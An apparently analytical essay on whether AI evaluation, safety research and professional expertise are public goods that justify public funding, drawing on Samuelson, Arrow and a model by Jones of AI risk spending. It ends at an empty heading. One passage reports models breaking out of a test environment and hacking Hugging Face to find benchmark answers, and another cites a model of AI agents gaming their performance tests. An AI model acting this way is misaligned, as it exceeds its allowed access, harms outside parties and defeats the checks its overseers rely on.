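# Public Funding of AI Evaluation, AI Safety Research and Human Skill as Public Goods

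## What a public good is, and how the three resources fit the definition

In economics, a public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for anyone else, and that is impractical to withhold from people who have not paid. National defence is the textbook example, and street lighting is another. Because much of the benefit goes to people who pay nothing, markets tend to supply too little of such goods. Economists have treated this as a reason for public spending since at least 1776, when Adam Smith wrote that the state has a duty to maintain public works that greatly benefit society but would never repay an individual who built them.

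People now apply the same reasoning to three resources related to artificial intelligence. Evaluation is any organised test of what an AI system can do, tends to do or fails to do. Safety research aims to make AI systems behave as intended and to detect or limit harm when they do not. Human skill here means the expertise of the doctors, programmers and auditors who can tell when an AI system has got something wrong. Calling such things public goods has become common, and *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues) collects several international statements that apply the idea to AI. Whether the label fits matters because the usual argument for public funding holds only to the extent that the good has the properties the argument assumes.

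### Rivalry and exclusion

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* defines a public good by abstract features of the good, regardless of who provides it. The word "public" is misleading because a public good need not be supplied by the state or be good for the public.

Economists classify goods by two features, rivalry and excludability. A good is rival if one person's use leaves less for others, as with a loaf of bread, and non-rival if it does not, as with a piece of music. Paul Samuelson built the modern theory on non-rival goods. In 1954 he defined a "collective consumption good" as one where each person's consumption "leads to no subtractions from any other individual's consumption of that good". He traced the theory back to Italian, Austrian and Scandinavian writers of the previous 75 years. Five years later Richard Musgrave introduced excludability. A good is excludable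 if someone can stop people from consuming it. Combining the two features gives four kinds of good.

| | Supplier can keep non-payers out | Supplier cannot practicably keep non-payers out |
|---|---|---|
| Rival | Private good: a loaf of bread | Common-pool resource: fish in the sea |
| Non-rival | Club good: a film in a half-empty cinema | Public good: street lighting |

Real goods often fall between the cells. A swimming pool is non-rival until it gets crowded. Radio was a public good for decades, because anyone with a set could tune in, and it became a club good once technology let broadcasters restrict their signals to subscribers. Law matters as much as technology, since courts do more than fences to keep strangers off a field. The economist James Buchanan called the orthodox definition "highly restrictive" in the chapter *Pure and Impure Public Goods*, hosted by Econlib. CORE Econ's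 textbook chapter *Market successes and failures* relaxes it by treating non-rivalry as the primary feature and describing club goods as "excludable public goods". Most economists keep the strict version, which requires both features and has the practical advantage of separating non-rival goods that can attract paying customers from those that cannot.

### Externalities and free riding

An externality is a harm or benefit of a decision that falls on people other than the one who decides. Factory smoke is a negative externality, and the pollination that a beekeeper's bees give the orchard next door is a positive one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a negative example from AI. If a system lets its users make intimate images of people without their consent, much of the harm falls on the victims, so the developer has less reason to spend money on prevention.

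Every public good creates a positive externality, because people who did not pay for it still benefit. But positive externalities can also come from goods that are not public. An orchard's gain from a neighboring beekeeper's bees is an externality, but that alone does not make pollination non-rival or make it impossible to keep anyone from benefiting.

Free riding means benefiting from a shared good while leaving others to pay for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with two people, Bob and Sally, and a radio station that costs 150 and is worth 100 to each of them. If they split the bill, each pays 75 and comes out 25 ahead. If only Bob pays, he loses 50 and Sally gains 100. If neither pays, there is no station and both get zero. Bob does better by not paying, whatever Sally does. If she pays, he gains 100 instead of 25, and if she doesn't, he gets zero instead of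 losing 50. The same is true for Sally, so neither pays and they go without the station, though both would have preferred to split the bill. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it can arise without malice or error on either side.

### When a shared good is worth its cost

Samuelson's condition settles how much of a public good a society ought to have. For a single project, as Usher (2006), in *Should the Samuelson Rule Be Modified to Account for the Marginal Cost*, puts it, the rule is to go ahead if the benefits to all citizens, added together, exceed the cost:

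b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ > c

Suppose a test that shows which AI systems are reliable enough for office use costs $10 million to build, and thirty organisations would each gain $1 million from the results. The test would be worth $30 million in total, so building it would leave the organisations $20 million better off as a group. But none of them would build it alone, because it would spend $10 million to gain $1 million. Appropriability is the share of an investment's value that the investor can capture. Here it is one thirtieth, and an organisation building the test alone would need at least one third to break even.

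Splitting the bill thirty ways would cost each organisation about $333,000 and leave it about $667,000 ahead. But if the other twenty-nine seem likely to cover the cost, an organisation does better by paying nothing and still getting the full $1 million benefit. Its $333,000 also won't save the project if the others seem unlikely to pay enough. An organisation has a selfish reason to pay only if its payment would decide whether the project is funded, and in a group of thirty, few will think theirs would.

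When a good can be supplied in larger or smaller amounts, the condition applies at the margin, so supply should increase until the sum of all users' marginal benefits equals the marginal cost. Suppose the builder can extend the test with further batches of tasks at $2 million each. The first extra batch is worth $200,000 to each of the thirty users, or $6 million in total. The second is worth $120,000 to each, or $3.6 million, and the third $50,000 to each, or $1.5 million. The builder should add two batches, because the third is worth less than it costs. If each user compared the price only with their own benefit, as buyers of a private good do, none of the thirty would buy even the first batch.

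Usher points out that Samuelson derived the rule for an all-knowing, all-powerful planner who did not have to collect taxes. Actual taxes lead some people to work less and others to put effort into avoiding the tax, so raising a dollar costs the public more than a dollar. One common correction is to require that the benefit from each dollar spent exceed this "marginal cost of public funds" rather than just exceed one dollar. The invented test returns $3 of benefit per dollar, so it meets this standard if raising a dollar costs the public less than $3, but a project returning $1.10 might not.

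Unlike the planner, a government also does not know what the test is worth to everybody. Organisations that expect to be charged in proportion to the benefit they report have a reason to understate it. How far people do this is disputed. The economist Leif Johansen objected that there was little evidence of systematic misstatement in elections. But even honest users may have trouble putting a figure on a test of an AI system, because its value lies partly in accidents that never happen.

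### What changes when non-payers can be shut out

If the builder of the test sells its results by subscription, the test is still non-rival but becomes a club good. At a price of $500,000, all thirty organisations subscribe, and the builder takes in $15 million, which covers the $10 million cost without taxpayer money.

That result depends on all thirty organisations valuing the test equally. Suppose the total value is still $30 million, but ten organisations value the test at $2 million each, ten at $800,000 and ten at $200,000. A builder who has to charge everyone the same price earns the most by charging $2 million, which brings in $20 million from ten buyers. Cutting the price to $800,000 would double the number of buyers but bring in only $16 million. At the higher price, twenty organisations go without results worth $10 million to them in total, although sharing the results with them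 would cost nothing. If the test had cost $25 million, no single price would have covered it, and the test would not have been built despite being worth $30 million to the organisations.

CORE Econ works through the same problem with a radio programme. If the programme were free, ten thousand people would listen, and their total benefit would be $75,000. If the station charges $6, four thousand of them stop listening and lose $12,000 of benefit. If the programme costs $40,000 to make, the station loses money at any price. If it costs $30,000, the station can make a profit, which is highest at a price of $7.50, when half the audience stops listening.

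Exclusion can get a good built, but it keeps some people from using it. With an AI test, the first to lose access would probably be small clinics, university researchers and journalists, who are also poorly placed to run their own tests.

### Three ways in which efforts combine

The arithmetic so far treats every contribution as money in one pot. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that efforts can combine in other ways, which affects how much free riding to expect. Suppose three parties put in efforts of 2, 5 and 9. If the total counts, as with cutting air pollution, the group gets 16. If the weakest effort counts, the group gets 2, as with a dyke around an island where each landowner maintains one stretch and the sea comes in at the lowest. If the best effort counts, the group gets 9, as when several laboratories look for a cure and one success is enough for everybody.

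Free riding should be mildest in the dyke case, because a landowner who skimps lowers the protection of the whole island, including his own farm, and nobody else's work can make up for it. It should be worst in the laboratory case, because any effort short of the best is wasted and everyone has a reason to wait for someone else. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested these predictions in experiments and found strong support for them.

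Blomquist and colleagues find all three patterns in AI safety. Common standards for assessing AI systems need contributions from many parties. Basic monitoring depends on the weakest effort, because unsafe development in one country can endanger the rest. A breakthrough in formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets its specification) would depend on the best effort, because it would be useful to everyone once anyone achieved it. By Hirshleifer's reasoning, the breakthrough needs a deliberate sponsor more than the other two do.

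The dyke example offers little reassurance about AI safety, because landowners on an island all want to stay dry, whereas a government that sees itself in a race may prefer the advantage it gets from a low safety standard to the protection it would share under a high one. A poor country may also be unable to pay for its share of the protection.

### Who pays and who produces

Even if a good deserves public money, it does not follow that civil servants should produce it. Governments pay private contractors to build roads and give grants to universities whose staff they do not employ. CORE Econ lists publicly funded research, subsidies and patents as remedies for too little research, and patents require no public spending on the research. A government that wanted better AI tests could run its own laboratory, hire a third-party evaluator (a body that tests AI systems it did not develop), or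 offer a prize.

Payment for a public good also doesn't have to come from general taxation. Ronald Coase showed that ship owners often paid for British lighthouses through dues at the ports, where the money was easy to collect. Lighthouses had been a standard example of something only the state could finance, because keepers couldn't bill passing ships. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes a similar arrangement for AI. A law requiring AI developers to insure themselves through a mutual company they jointly owned would in effect make them buy into a joint venture on safety research, without the state handling the money.

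How a good is funded can also change what kind of good it is. The economist Boudewijn Bouckaert suggested that goods may be public because the state provides them, because once something is free, nobody has a reason to invent a way to exclude people who don't pay. The conjecture may be wrong in general, but it is a good reason not to assume that a good's current degree of openness is inherent to it.

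### Benchmarks, findings and skill

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. It is non-rival in the ordinary sense, since a thousand laboratories can download the same file. But exposure makes it less useful, because published test questions often end up, by accident or on purpose, in developers' training data, and a model can then score well from memory. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) describes this problem, which is called contamination. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, therefore describes benchmarks as non-rival in use but "subtractable in maintenance", meaning that they decay without upkeep.

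Benchmarks lose their value in two ways. A developer that trains on the test questions spoils the measurement for everyone else, much as one trawler leaves fewer fish for the others. But benchmarks also lose value even when no one cheats. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, stress that a question distinguishes between systems only while its difficulty is close to what the best of them can do. Systems passed the human level on SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks, within eighteen months of its release. Rules against cheating would not prevent this kind of obsolescence, so someone has to keep paying for new and harder questions.

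Benchmarks are also easier to restrict than the word "public" suggests. *Charting the European LLM Benchmarking Landscape* (2025) sorts them by access, from fully open data sets, through sets that researchers may use on request, to closed ones that a company keeps to itself. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that producers commonly release one set of questions for developers to experiment with and hold back another. The results of a held-out test, whose questions are hidden so that developers cannot train on them, may still be open to everyone, which makes the results a public good. If the producer also restricts the results to paying customers, the whole benchmark is a club good. Charging for results is a separate decision from hiding the questions, so hiding the questions does not solve the free-rider problem.

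A safety finding does not wear out with use. If one laboratory works out how to detect deception in a model, every other laboratory can use the method too. The discoverer can, however, keep it secret. Blomquist and colleagues observe that intellectual property rights may restrict safety knowledge for a time, although it tends to spread eventually, helped by the field's usual practice of publishing openly. They also distinguish this knowledge from the researchers' time and computing power needed to produce it, which are rival and excludable and which a laboratory has to buy. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* emphasises the resulting cost structure, with a large fixed cost at the start and benefits that later spill over to others.

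A developer that keeps a safety finding secret can prevent rivals from using it, but cannot so easily exclude the general public from its benefits. If the finding makes the developer's own products cause fewer accidents, people are safer whether or not they bought those products. A secret safety method therefore still produces some external benefit, though less than it would if other companies used it in their systems.

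Human skill is the hardest of the three resources to classify. A radiologist's skill is a private good, because the radiologist owns it and sells it by the hour, and an hour spent in one hospital is not available to another. The Stanford Encyclopedia likewise treats an engineering degree as private to its holder, but notes that everyone benefits from living among educated people.

*The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons* (Lovett, 2026) applies a similar idea to whole professions. Lovett's "cognitive commons" is a profession's pool of deep expertise, which every organisation in the field depends on and none owns. An employer can hire people others have trained, or rely on regulators whose inspectors learned the trade elsewhere, without training anyone itself. Novices become experts largely by doing junior work, so an employer that gives this work to a machine keeps the whole saving, while the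 whole profession bears the loss of future experts.

Lovett describes this pool of experts as both a public good and a commons, though the two descriptions conflict. The pool behaves like a common-pool resource when employers compete for the same scarce experts, because each hire leaves fewer for the rest. The assurance that competent people would notice if a widely used AI system began to make dangerous mistakes is closer to a true public good. Both depend on a steady supply of newcomers. Unlike fishing in a fishery, using the pool does not in itself deplete it, since practice maintains skill, but the pool will shrink if the people who retire are not replaced. Lovett presents depletion across a whole profession as a prediction, not something anyone has yet observed. That outcome is not inevitable, since Elinor Ostrom found many communities that managed shared resources by their own rules.

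None of the three resources is a pure public good, so the usual argument for public funding does not automatically apply to all of them, and each needs a separate case. A benchmark needs continual upkeep, and its operator may be able to charge for the results. A safety finding lasts, but its discoverer has to be willing to share it. A profession's skill depends on thousands of separate decisions about whom to train.

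## The case that markets supply too little evaluation and safety research

The claim that companies will not pay for enough AI testing and safety research rests on an older argument about science in general. The Cato Institute (2020), which is sceptical of state funding for research, traces that argument to Francis Bacon, who held in 1605 that no individual could capture the full benefits of pure science. Vannevar Bush, who ran the United States' wartime research programme, drew on Bacon in 1945 to argue that the government should keep funding science in peacetime. Economists gave the argument its modern form around 1960.

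### Nelson and Arrow on knowledge as a product

In 1959 the economist Richard Nelson published "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research", which explains why companies spend less on basic research than would be best for society. Applied research aims at a particular product, so a company has some idea of what it could gain. Basic research is harder to direct toward a chosen result. Nelson's example was Louis Pasteur, who accidentally gave some chickens a weak strain of cholera. When he later gave the same birds a fresh culture that should have killed them, they stayed healthy, and he began studying why. The results of such work might be useful in a different business from that of the company that paid for it. The company could not patent a law of nature, and it might wait many years for any income. Nelson expected companies with many different products to fund the most basic research,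 because they are more likely to have a use for a surprising result.

Some companies pay for basic research. AcaWiki's *Why do firms do basic research (with their own money)?* summarises the economist Nathan Rosenberg's explanation that established firms can plan far ahead, and that others make basic findings by accident while working on something practical. Nelson had already argued that such spending does not show that the market funds enough research. If a company captures only part of the benefit and still finds the last dollar worth spending, that dollar must be worth more than a dollar to society, so society would gain from further spending. This inference holds only if publicly funded research is as good and as cheap as private research, which Nelson acknowledged was hard to establish.

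Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, gave three reasons to expect too little research from a free market. One is that research is risky. Nobody can predict what it will find, and a company cannot easily insure itself against failure because the insurance would weaken its incentive to succeed.

Another reason is limited appropriability, which means that a discoverer can't collect the full value of a discovery. Suppose someone finds, after elaborate tests, that a certain metal resists heat. To collect the full value, they would have to charge everyone who uses the metal for that reason, and every inventor who tests related metals because of the finding. No workable patent law would let them charge all of these people. The problem is worst for basic research, which is useful only as an input to more research.

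Arrow's remaining reason is that a finding costs the same to produce whether one factory uses it or a thousand do. A discoverer who charges for it or keeps it secret therefore shuts out users who could benefit at almost no extra cost. Selling it is also difficult, because buyers cannot tell what information is worth until they have it, and by then they have no need to pay. A researcher who tried to sell an AI company a new way of detecting deception in its models would run into the same problem.

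Arrow concluded that the best allocation would require finance from the government "or some other agency not governed by profit-and-loss criteria", which could include universities and philanthropists. He acknowledged that a funder would have to decide how much to spend with little evidence beyond the returns on past research, and keep recipients efficient while paying them for effort instead of results.

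In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, Nelson (2006) still agreed with most of his old paper but had come to find the "market failure" framing incomplete, because showing that markets do something badly does not explain what universities do well. He had also wrongly assumed that nobody could patent scientific findings. Courts had since upheld patents on isolated genes and purified proteins. How much of a finding's value its discoverer can capture depends partly on the law, and Nelson thought patents on basic findings did harm by letting their owners exclude other researchers.

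### A benchmark as a signal that wears out

Esposito and Zhang apply this reasoning to AI benchmarks in a formal model. It starts from the idea that a benchmark score is a noisy signal of something nobody can observe directly, the quality of the system:

s = q + ξ + ε/B

Here s is the score and q is the system's true quality. ξ is systematic bias, such as inflation from contamination, and ε is random error. B is the benchmark's validity, which here means its power to tell the best systems apart. The lower the validity, the larger the random error in the score.

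Suppose that ε has a standard deviation of 6 points and that one system scores 4 points higher than another. If B is 3, the typical error in each score is 2 points, and the probability that the higher-scoring system is really better is about 92%. If B falls to 1, the typical error is 6 points and the probability drops to about 68%. Both figures assume that the errors follow a bell curve, that the bias is the same for both systems and that nothing else is known about them. Raising B reduces only the random error, so even a very precise benchmark can give scores that are consistently too high or too low.

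Validity is the sum of what the individual questions, or items, contribute:

B = Σ ωⱼ φ(θⱼ − c)(1 − zⱼ)

Each item has a weight ω, a difficulty θ and an exposure z between 0 and 1, which measures how familiar developers or their models are with it. The best systems have capability c. The function φ is highest when difficulty equals capability and falls as difficulty moves above or below it, because an item that all systems pass or all fail can't show which is better. An item with an exposure of one half counts for half as much as an unexposed one. As c rises, B falls for the same set of questions.

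Replacement questions have to be harder than the ones they replace. Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of writing a question rises faster than its difficulty, because few people can write one that defeats the best systems. The writer needs to know the subject deeply, establish the right answer where experts disagree, and foresee how a model might give a plausible answer without solving the problem. In their view, ten thousand less expert people could not do the work of a hundred of the best. The assumption would be less plausible if AI systems could write and check hard questions.

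Their evidence for scarcity is pay data from micro1, a company that recruits experts and supplies them for AI training and evaluation work. More than a thousand professionals in law, medicine, engineering and finance earned on average 15 to 25% more per hour on the platform than in their main jobs. The premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter, after controlling for field, credentials and experience. The company has a commercial interest in the idea that expert evaluation work is scarce and valuable. The figures may be accurate, but they come from one seller and don't show whether hard questions are getting more expensive as AI improves. A large AI company that wanted hard questions could still afford them at this premium.

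### What a producer who captures 30% would invest

Whether anyone wants to pay for a valid benchmark depends on appropriability, the share of the benchmark's value that its producer captures, which Esposito and Zhang call α. The best investment for society maximises V − C, the benchmark's value minus its cost, but a private producer maximises αV − C. Esposito and Zhang prove that the producer invests less than is best for society whenever α is below 1.

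They give no numbers for this result, but an invented example shows how it works. Suppose the benchmark's value to society is 20√I, where I is the investment and both are in millions of dollars. After $I million has been invested, the next million adds about $10/√I million in value. Further spending is worthwhile until that added value falls to $1 million, at I = 100. The benchmark is then worth $200 million and costs $100 million, for a net benefit of $100 million.

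A producer that captures 30% gains only 3/√I from the next million and stops at I = 9, where it takes in $18 million and makes a profit of $9 million. Investing the full $100 million would bring in $60 million, a loss of $40 million. Other values of α give the following results.

| Share captured (α) | Producer invests ($m) | Net benefit to society ($m) | Benefit lost ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 100 | 0 |
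| 90% | 81 | 99 | 1 |
| 50% | 25 | 75 | 25 |
| 30% | 9 | 51 | 49 |
| 10% | 1 | 19 | 81 |

The drop from $100 million to $9 million also depends on the assumption that value grows with the square root of investment. If value grew with the logarithm of investment instead, and the best level were still $100 million, the producer who captures 30% of the value would invest $30 million.

The table shows why the size of α matters. A producer who captures 90% underinvests by $19 million, but society loses only $1 million, and a public programme to fix this might cost more than that. Esposito and Zhang list the real value of α, and whether it varies between fields, as open questions. Their proof therefore shows that producers underinvest, but not by how much.

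Esposito and Zhang also describe a problem that more private money could make worse. A developer gains from any benchmark on which its own system does well, so it has a reason to influence which questions a benchmark includes, or to build one itself. They expect too few independent benchmarks and too many that favor particular developers. Companies that use AI also run their own checks and do not pool the results, so total spending on evaluation can be high while the supply of shared results stays small.

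### Spillovers between rival developers

The San Francisco Fed's *Reasons for Public Support of Research and Development* (1998) describes how research spills over to other firms, which can "free-ride" on a discovery. Safety research has the same problem, and in AI those other firms are often the discoverer's direct competitors.

Suppose a safety method would cost $60 million to develop and would save each of two rival developers $80 million in accident losses. Unlike Bob and Sally with their radio station, either company would rather pay for it alone than go without, because it would still gain $20 million. But each would much prefer that the other paid, because it would then gain $80 million.

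If the two companies must decide at the same time without talking, one equilibrium is for each to do the work with a probability of 25%. Waiting then has an expected value of $20 million (25% of $80 million), the same as doing the work, so neither gains by changing its plan. The chance that both wait is 75% times 75%, or about 56%. With five companies, the chance that all of them wait rises to about 70%, whereas a company with no rivals would certainly do the work. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. Real companies can talk, watch each other and reconsider next year, and the problem disappears if everyone knows who will do the work. Delay is therefore more likely than permanent neglect, though a year's delay could matter when the systems are improving quickly.

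Competition also gives companies a reason to keep safety methods secret. A company that publishes a method it paid for may lose customers if the method makes a competitor's product more reliable.

These incentives do not affect all safety research equally. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* distinguishes frequent failures from rare disasters. Chatbots that make things up annoy customers and keep banks from using them for important work, so a developer that solves the problem can expect to sell more. Customers are much less likely to notice that a developer has reduced the risk of a rare catastrophe. As evidence of neglect, the paper cites press reports that leading companies rushed tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them only after releasing the model. It also cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted safety research given higher priority. The survey shows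 that concern extends well beyond AI companies' critics, but it does not establish that the market undersupplies safety research.

Companies have even less reason to invest in safety when customers cannot tell how safe a product is. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) was an early paper to make this argument about AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that companies may also lose market share to less cautious competitors if they delay a release for extra testing.

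An incident in July 2026 showed how failures of AI safety can harm outsiders. OpenAI was testing two models on a benchmark of offensive hacking skills when the models broke out of their closed environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to look for the answers. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Preventing the Next Hugging Face Hack* uses the case to urge Congress to fund research on reliable AI, which it calls a collective good. It attributes the slow progress of this research to competition between companies and to the difficulty of the work. Only the competition is clearly a market failure. Difficult research is expensive whoever pays for it, so difficulty is a reason for public funding mainly when it makes returns too uncertain for private investors, as Arrow argued.

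### AI safety as a global public good

Governments face a similar temptation to wait for each other, because safety research paid for by one country also protects the rest. In March 2025, Blomquist and fifteen colleagues from institutions including Oxford, Tsinghua University and the Carnegie Endowment examined whether it helps to call AI safety a global public good. They write that a government may also fear that its rivals will spend on more powerful AI while it spends on safety.

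In their view, the definition fits safety knowledge, open testing tools, safety protocols and incident response procedures, but not the computing power, funding and specialists that safety work needs. The hard cases are safety tools that also make AI more powerful, which is called capability spillover. For example, research into what goes on inside a model can help people oversee it, but it can also help a developer build a stronger one. A government that sees AI as a source of military or economic advantage may then want to keep such a tool to itself, even though sharing it would make everyone safer. Blomquist and colleagues try to separate work that countries could share safely, such as monitoring tools and shutdown mechanisms, from work closely tied to capability, such as alignment research. Evaluation frameworks fall into both groups because some of them require sophisticated AI reasoning,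 so the work may need sorting project by project.

They draw several lessons from other fields:

- Nuclear safety developed mainly through national rules. The accident at Three Mile Island drove improvements in the United States that later contributed to international standards. Blomquist and colleagues take this as a reason to start with national and regional measures.
- In climate talks, poorer countries feared that limits on emissions would hold back their growth, and the UN climate convention adopted the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities". AI safety rules could raise the same objection in countries that did little to create the risk.
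- In public health, surveillance has to reach every country because a disease can start anywhere. This is their model for the basic monitoring of AI, where the weakest effort counts.

The nuclear example is less encouraging than it looks because the improvements followed an accident. Blomquist and colleagues themselves say that adding safety measures to an AI system already in use will probably be far harder.

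They also see risks in the label. If safety is everyone's responsibility, the few companies and governments that build the most powerful systems may feel less responsible for it. Companies may also invest less if they expect to bear the costs and then have to share their findings. And some countries may not need a global scheme. The economist Mancur Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member gains enough from a public good to provide it whatever the others do. A large country with much to lose from an AI accident might be such a member.

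### When underinvestment calls for public money

The National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999) reviewed several theoretical objections to public support for research and upheld the general presumption that markets alone would fund too little of it. That presumption covers science as a whole. The public should pay for a particular kind of AI test or safety research only if private funders can capture little of its benefit and no cheaper remedy exists.

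Developers can probably capture much of the value of research that makes products more reliable, but little of the value of research on rare catastrophes, where most of the people protected are not customers. Testing falls in between, because a developer gains a good deal from testing its own product before release but little from an independent comparison that its competitors, their customers and regulators can all use. Competition can also increase safety spending. Using a theoretical model of an AI supply chain, Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, found that competition generally leads companies that build on a shared AI model to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The supplier of the shared model may still spend too little because it does not receive the full value of its spending.

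Several remedies would raise α without spending public money on research. One is a law that makes developers pay for the harm they cause. In the invented example, if such a law raised α from 30% to 90%, it would recover $48 million of the lost $49 million. Unlike a patent, it would not keep anyone from using the research. But it would do little about a catastrophe that cost more than the developer could pay. Other options include mandatory insurance, joint research and subscriptions, though each has gaps.

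Raising public money has its own cost. If raising a dollar in taxes costs the public $1.30, the best total investment in the example falls from $100 million to about $59 million. That is still more than six times what the producer would invest, so the example still supports public funding, but in a smaller amount.

Companies might also reduce the danger by slowing down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two profit-seeking firms that each choose how fast to develop AI while safety measures improve at a steady rate. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that, in a model of this kind, racing cannot occur when the shared risk is high but can continue forever when it is low, and that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain. Slowing down would give safety research time to catch up, but someone would still have to fund that research, whose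 progress is assumed in the first model.

Spending more on safety may also achieve less than expected. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models an economy in which AI agents can divert computing power from useful work to gaming their performance tests. Diversion raises the risk of a loss that hits every firm, but each firm treats that risk as given because it contributes so little to it. Owners can pay for checks that make diversion less attractive. When all owners do this, the extra useful work raises demand for labour and pushes up wages. Higher wages make useful work less profitable, which partly restores the agents' incentive to divert. More checking therefore does not necessarily leave people better off. A small coordinated shift of money from AI capacity to checking can make them better off, which suggests that a subsidy for checking may accomplish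 little if spending on AI capacity stays the same.

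## How much spending the size of the risk could justify

The arguments about underinvestment imply that AI safety needs more money, but not how much. Economists usually estimate the amount with cost-benefit analysis, which puts a price on small reductions in people's risk of death. If ten thousand people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life. American agencies use values of about $10 million, which they estimate mainly from the extra pay people get for dangerous jobs.

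At that price, an average American would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death, more than a year of US GDP per person (about $85,000). The Stanford economist Jones (2025) built a model on this observation in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* The paper starts by comparing AI with Covid-19. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%, and many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large. Jones concedes there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount.

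### A choice between consumption and safety

Jones represents the whole population by one typical person, who divides an income y between consumption c and spending x on reducing the risk from AI. At the end of a period, which lasts ten years in the main version, AI may cause human extinction. The probability that it does, δ(x), falls as spending rises. The person chooses x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) βV

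Here u(c) is the satisfaction from consumption during the period, V is the value of life afterwards, and β is a discount for the wait. Spending is at its best level when moving one more dollar from consumption to safety would bring no gain:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) βV

The left side is the satisfaction the person loses by consuming a dollar less. The right side is the drop in the probability of extinction that the dollar buys, multiplied by the value of the life it protects. If s is the share of income that goes to safety, the condition can also take this form:

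s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

The effectiveness of spending, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when everyone spends 1% more. The value of a person's remaining life, v, is a multiple of yearly consumption. Jones puts it at about 180, because $10 million is roughly 180 times the $56,000 that an average American consumes in a year. With a risk of 1% and an η of 0.01, the product is

0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

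so it could be best to spend about 1.8% of income on safety. An η of 0.01 is a modest assumption, since it means that 1% more spending by everybody would lower the risk only from 1% to 0.9999%.

### Results of the full model

The full model replaces the fixed η with a curve. Part of the risk remains however much people spend, and each further dollar removes a little less of the rest. In the baseline case, the risk is 1%, half of it is removable, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Jones finds that the best choice in this case is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Changing one assumption at a time gives the following results.

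| Change from the baseline | Best spending (% of GDP a year) |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2 |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 |
| The danger comes after twenty years | 10.2 |
| People also value one future generation | 29.5 |

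More effective spending can lower the best amount, as in the 80% row, because the same protection then costs less.

Jones also ran ten million simulations with random values for the main assumptions, including risks between 0 and 2%. The optimal level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, and it was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs. It was zero in 33.1% of them, which happens when even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. Jones estimates that the first dollar buys about $3 worth in the baseline case. It would buy only 60 cents' worth if spending were five times less effective, or 30 cents' worth if the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%.

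These results are too high because the March 2025 draft of the paper measures spending in ten-year periods but the value of life in single years of consumption, so it counts ten years of forgone consumption as one. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person. It would lower each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The cost is about four times the benefit, so 15.8% can't be the best level of spending.

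With both in the same unit, the best spending is zero in the baseline case and in most of the simulations. The figures of 8.3% and 15.8% then correspond to risks of 5% and 10%, ten times those in the table. Those risks match the median answers that more than 2,500 AI researchers gave to differently worded survey questions. The rough figure of 1.8% becomes 0.18% a year over ten years, or about $50 billion a year for the United States. The abstract of Jones's published chapter repeats the claim that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is worthwhile in most cases. With consistent units and the other baseline assumptions, justifying that much spending would take a risk of about 2.6%.

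### Why one person acting alone would spend nothing

Avoiding human extinction from AI is about as pure a public good as exists. People who don't pay for it can't be excluded from the benefit, and one person's survival leaves no less for others. Jones's model includes this feature by making the risk depend on the total that all N people spend. In the model, however, the typical person chooses the spending level for everyone, so each extra dollar per person adds N dollars to the total.

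A real person who pays alone adds only one dollar. The risk then moves by 1/N as much, while the payer still gives up the whole dollar. The condition for the best level of spending becomes

u′(c) = −(1/N) δ′(x) βV

Suppose the risk is 10% and the other baseline assumptions hold. If everyone together spent a year's GDP, they would get safety worth about three years' GDP, or $3 for each dollar. One American paying alone would get $3 divided by 330 million for each dollar, about a millionth of a cent. Even the first dollar would bring them far less than it cost, so a self-interested person would contribute nothing, however seriously they took the danger. In this example, the same is true in any group of more than a handful of people.

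The lone payer's dollar is again worth $3 in total to all 330 million people, so the spending passes Samuelson's test that the total benefit should exceed the cost. Jones's result is therefore the amount a planner would choose, and self-interested people would not contribute that much voluntarily. Jones leaves open how to collect the money, but asks whether governments should tax the chips that run AI systems and spend the revenue on safety research.

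The argument is weaker for people who care about strangers, which is why philanthropists pay for safety research. It is also weaker for a large country, which may gain enough to act alone, as in Olson's "privileged" groups.

### A case based on people alive today

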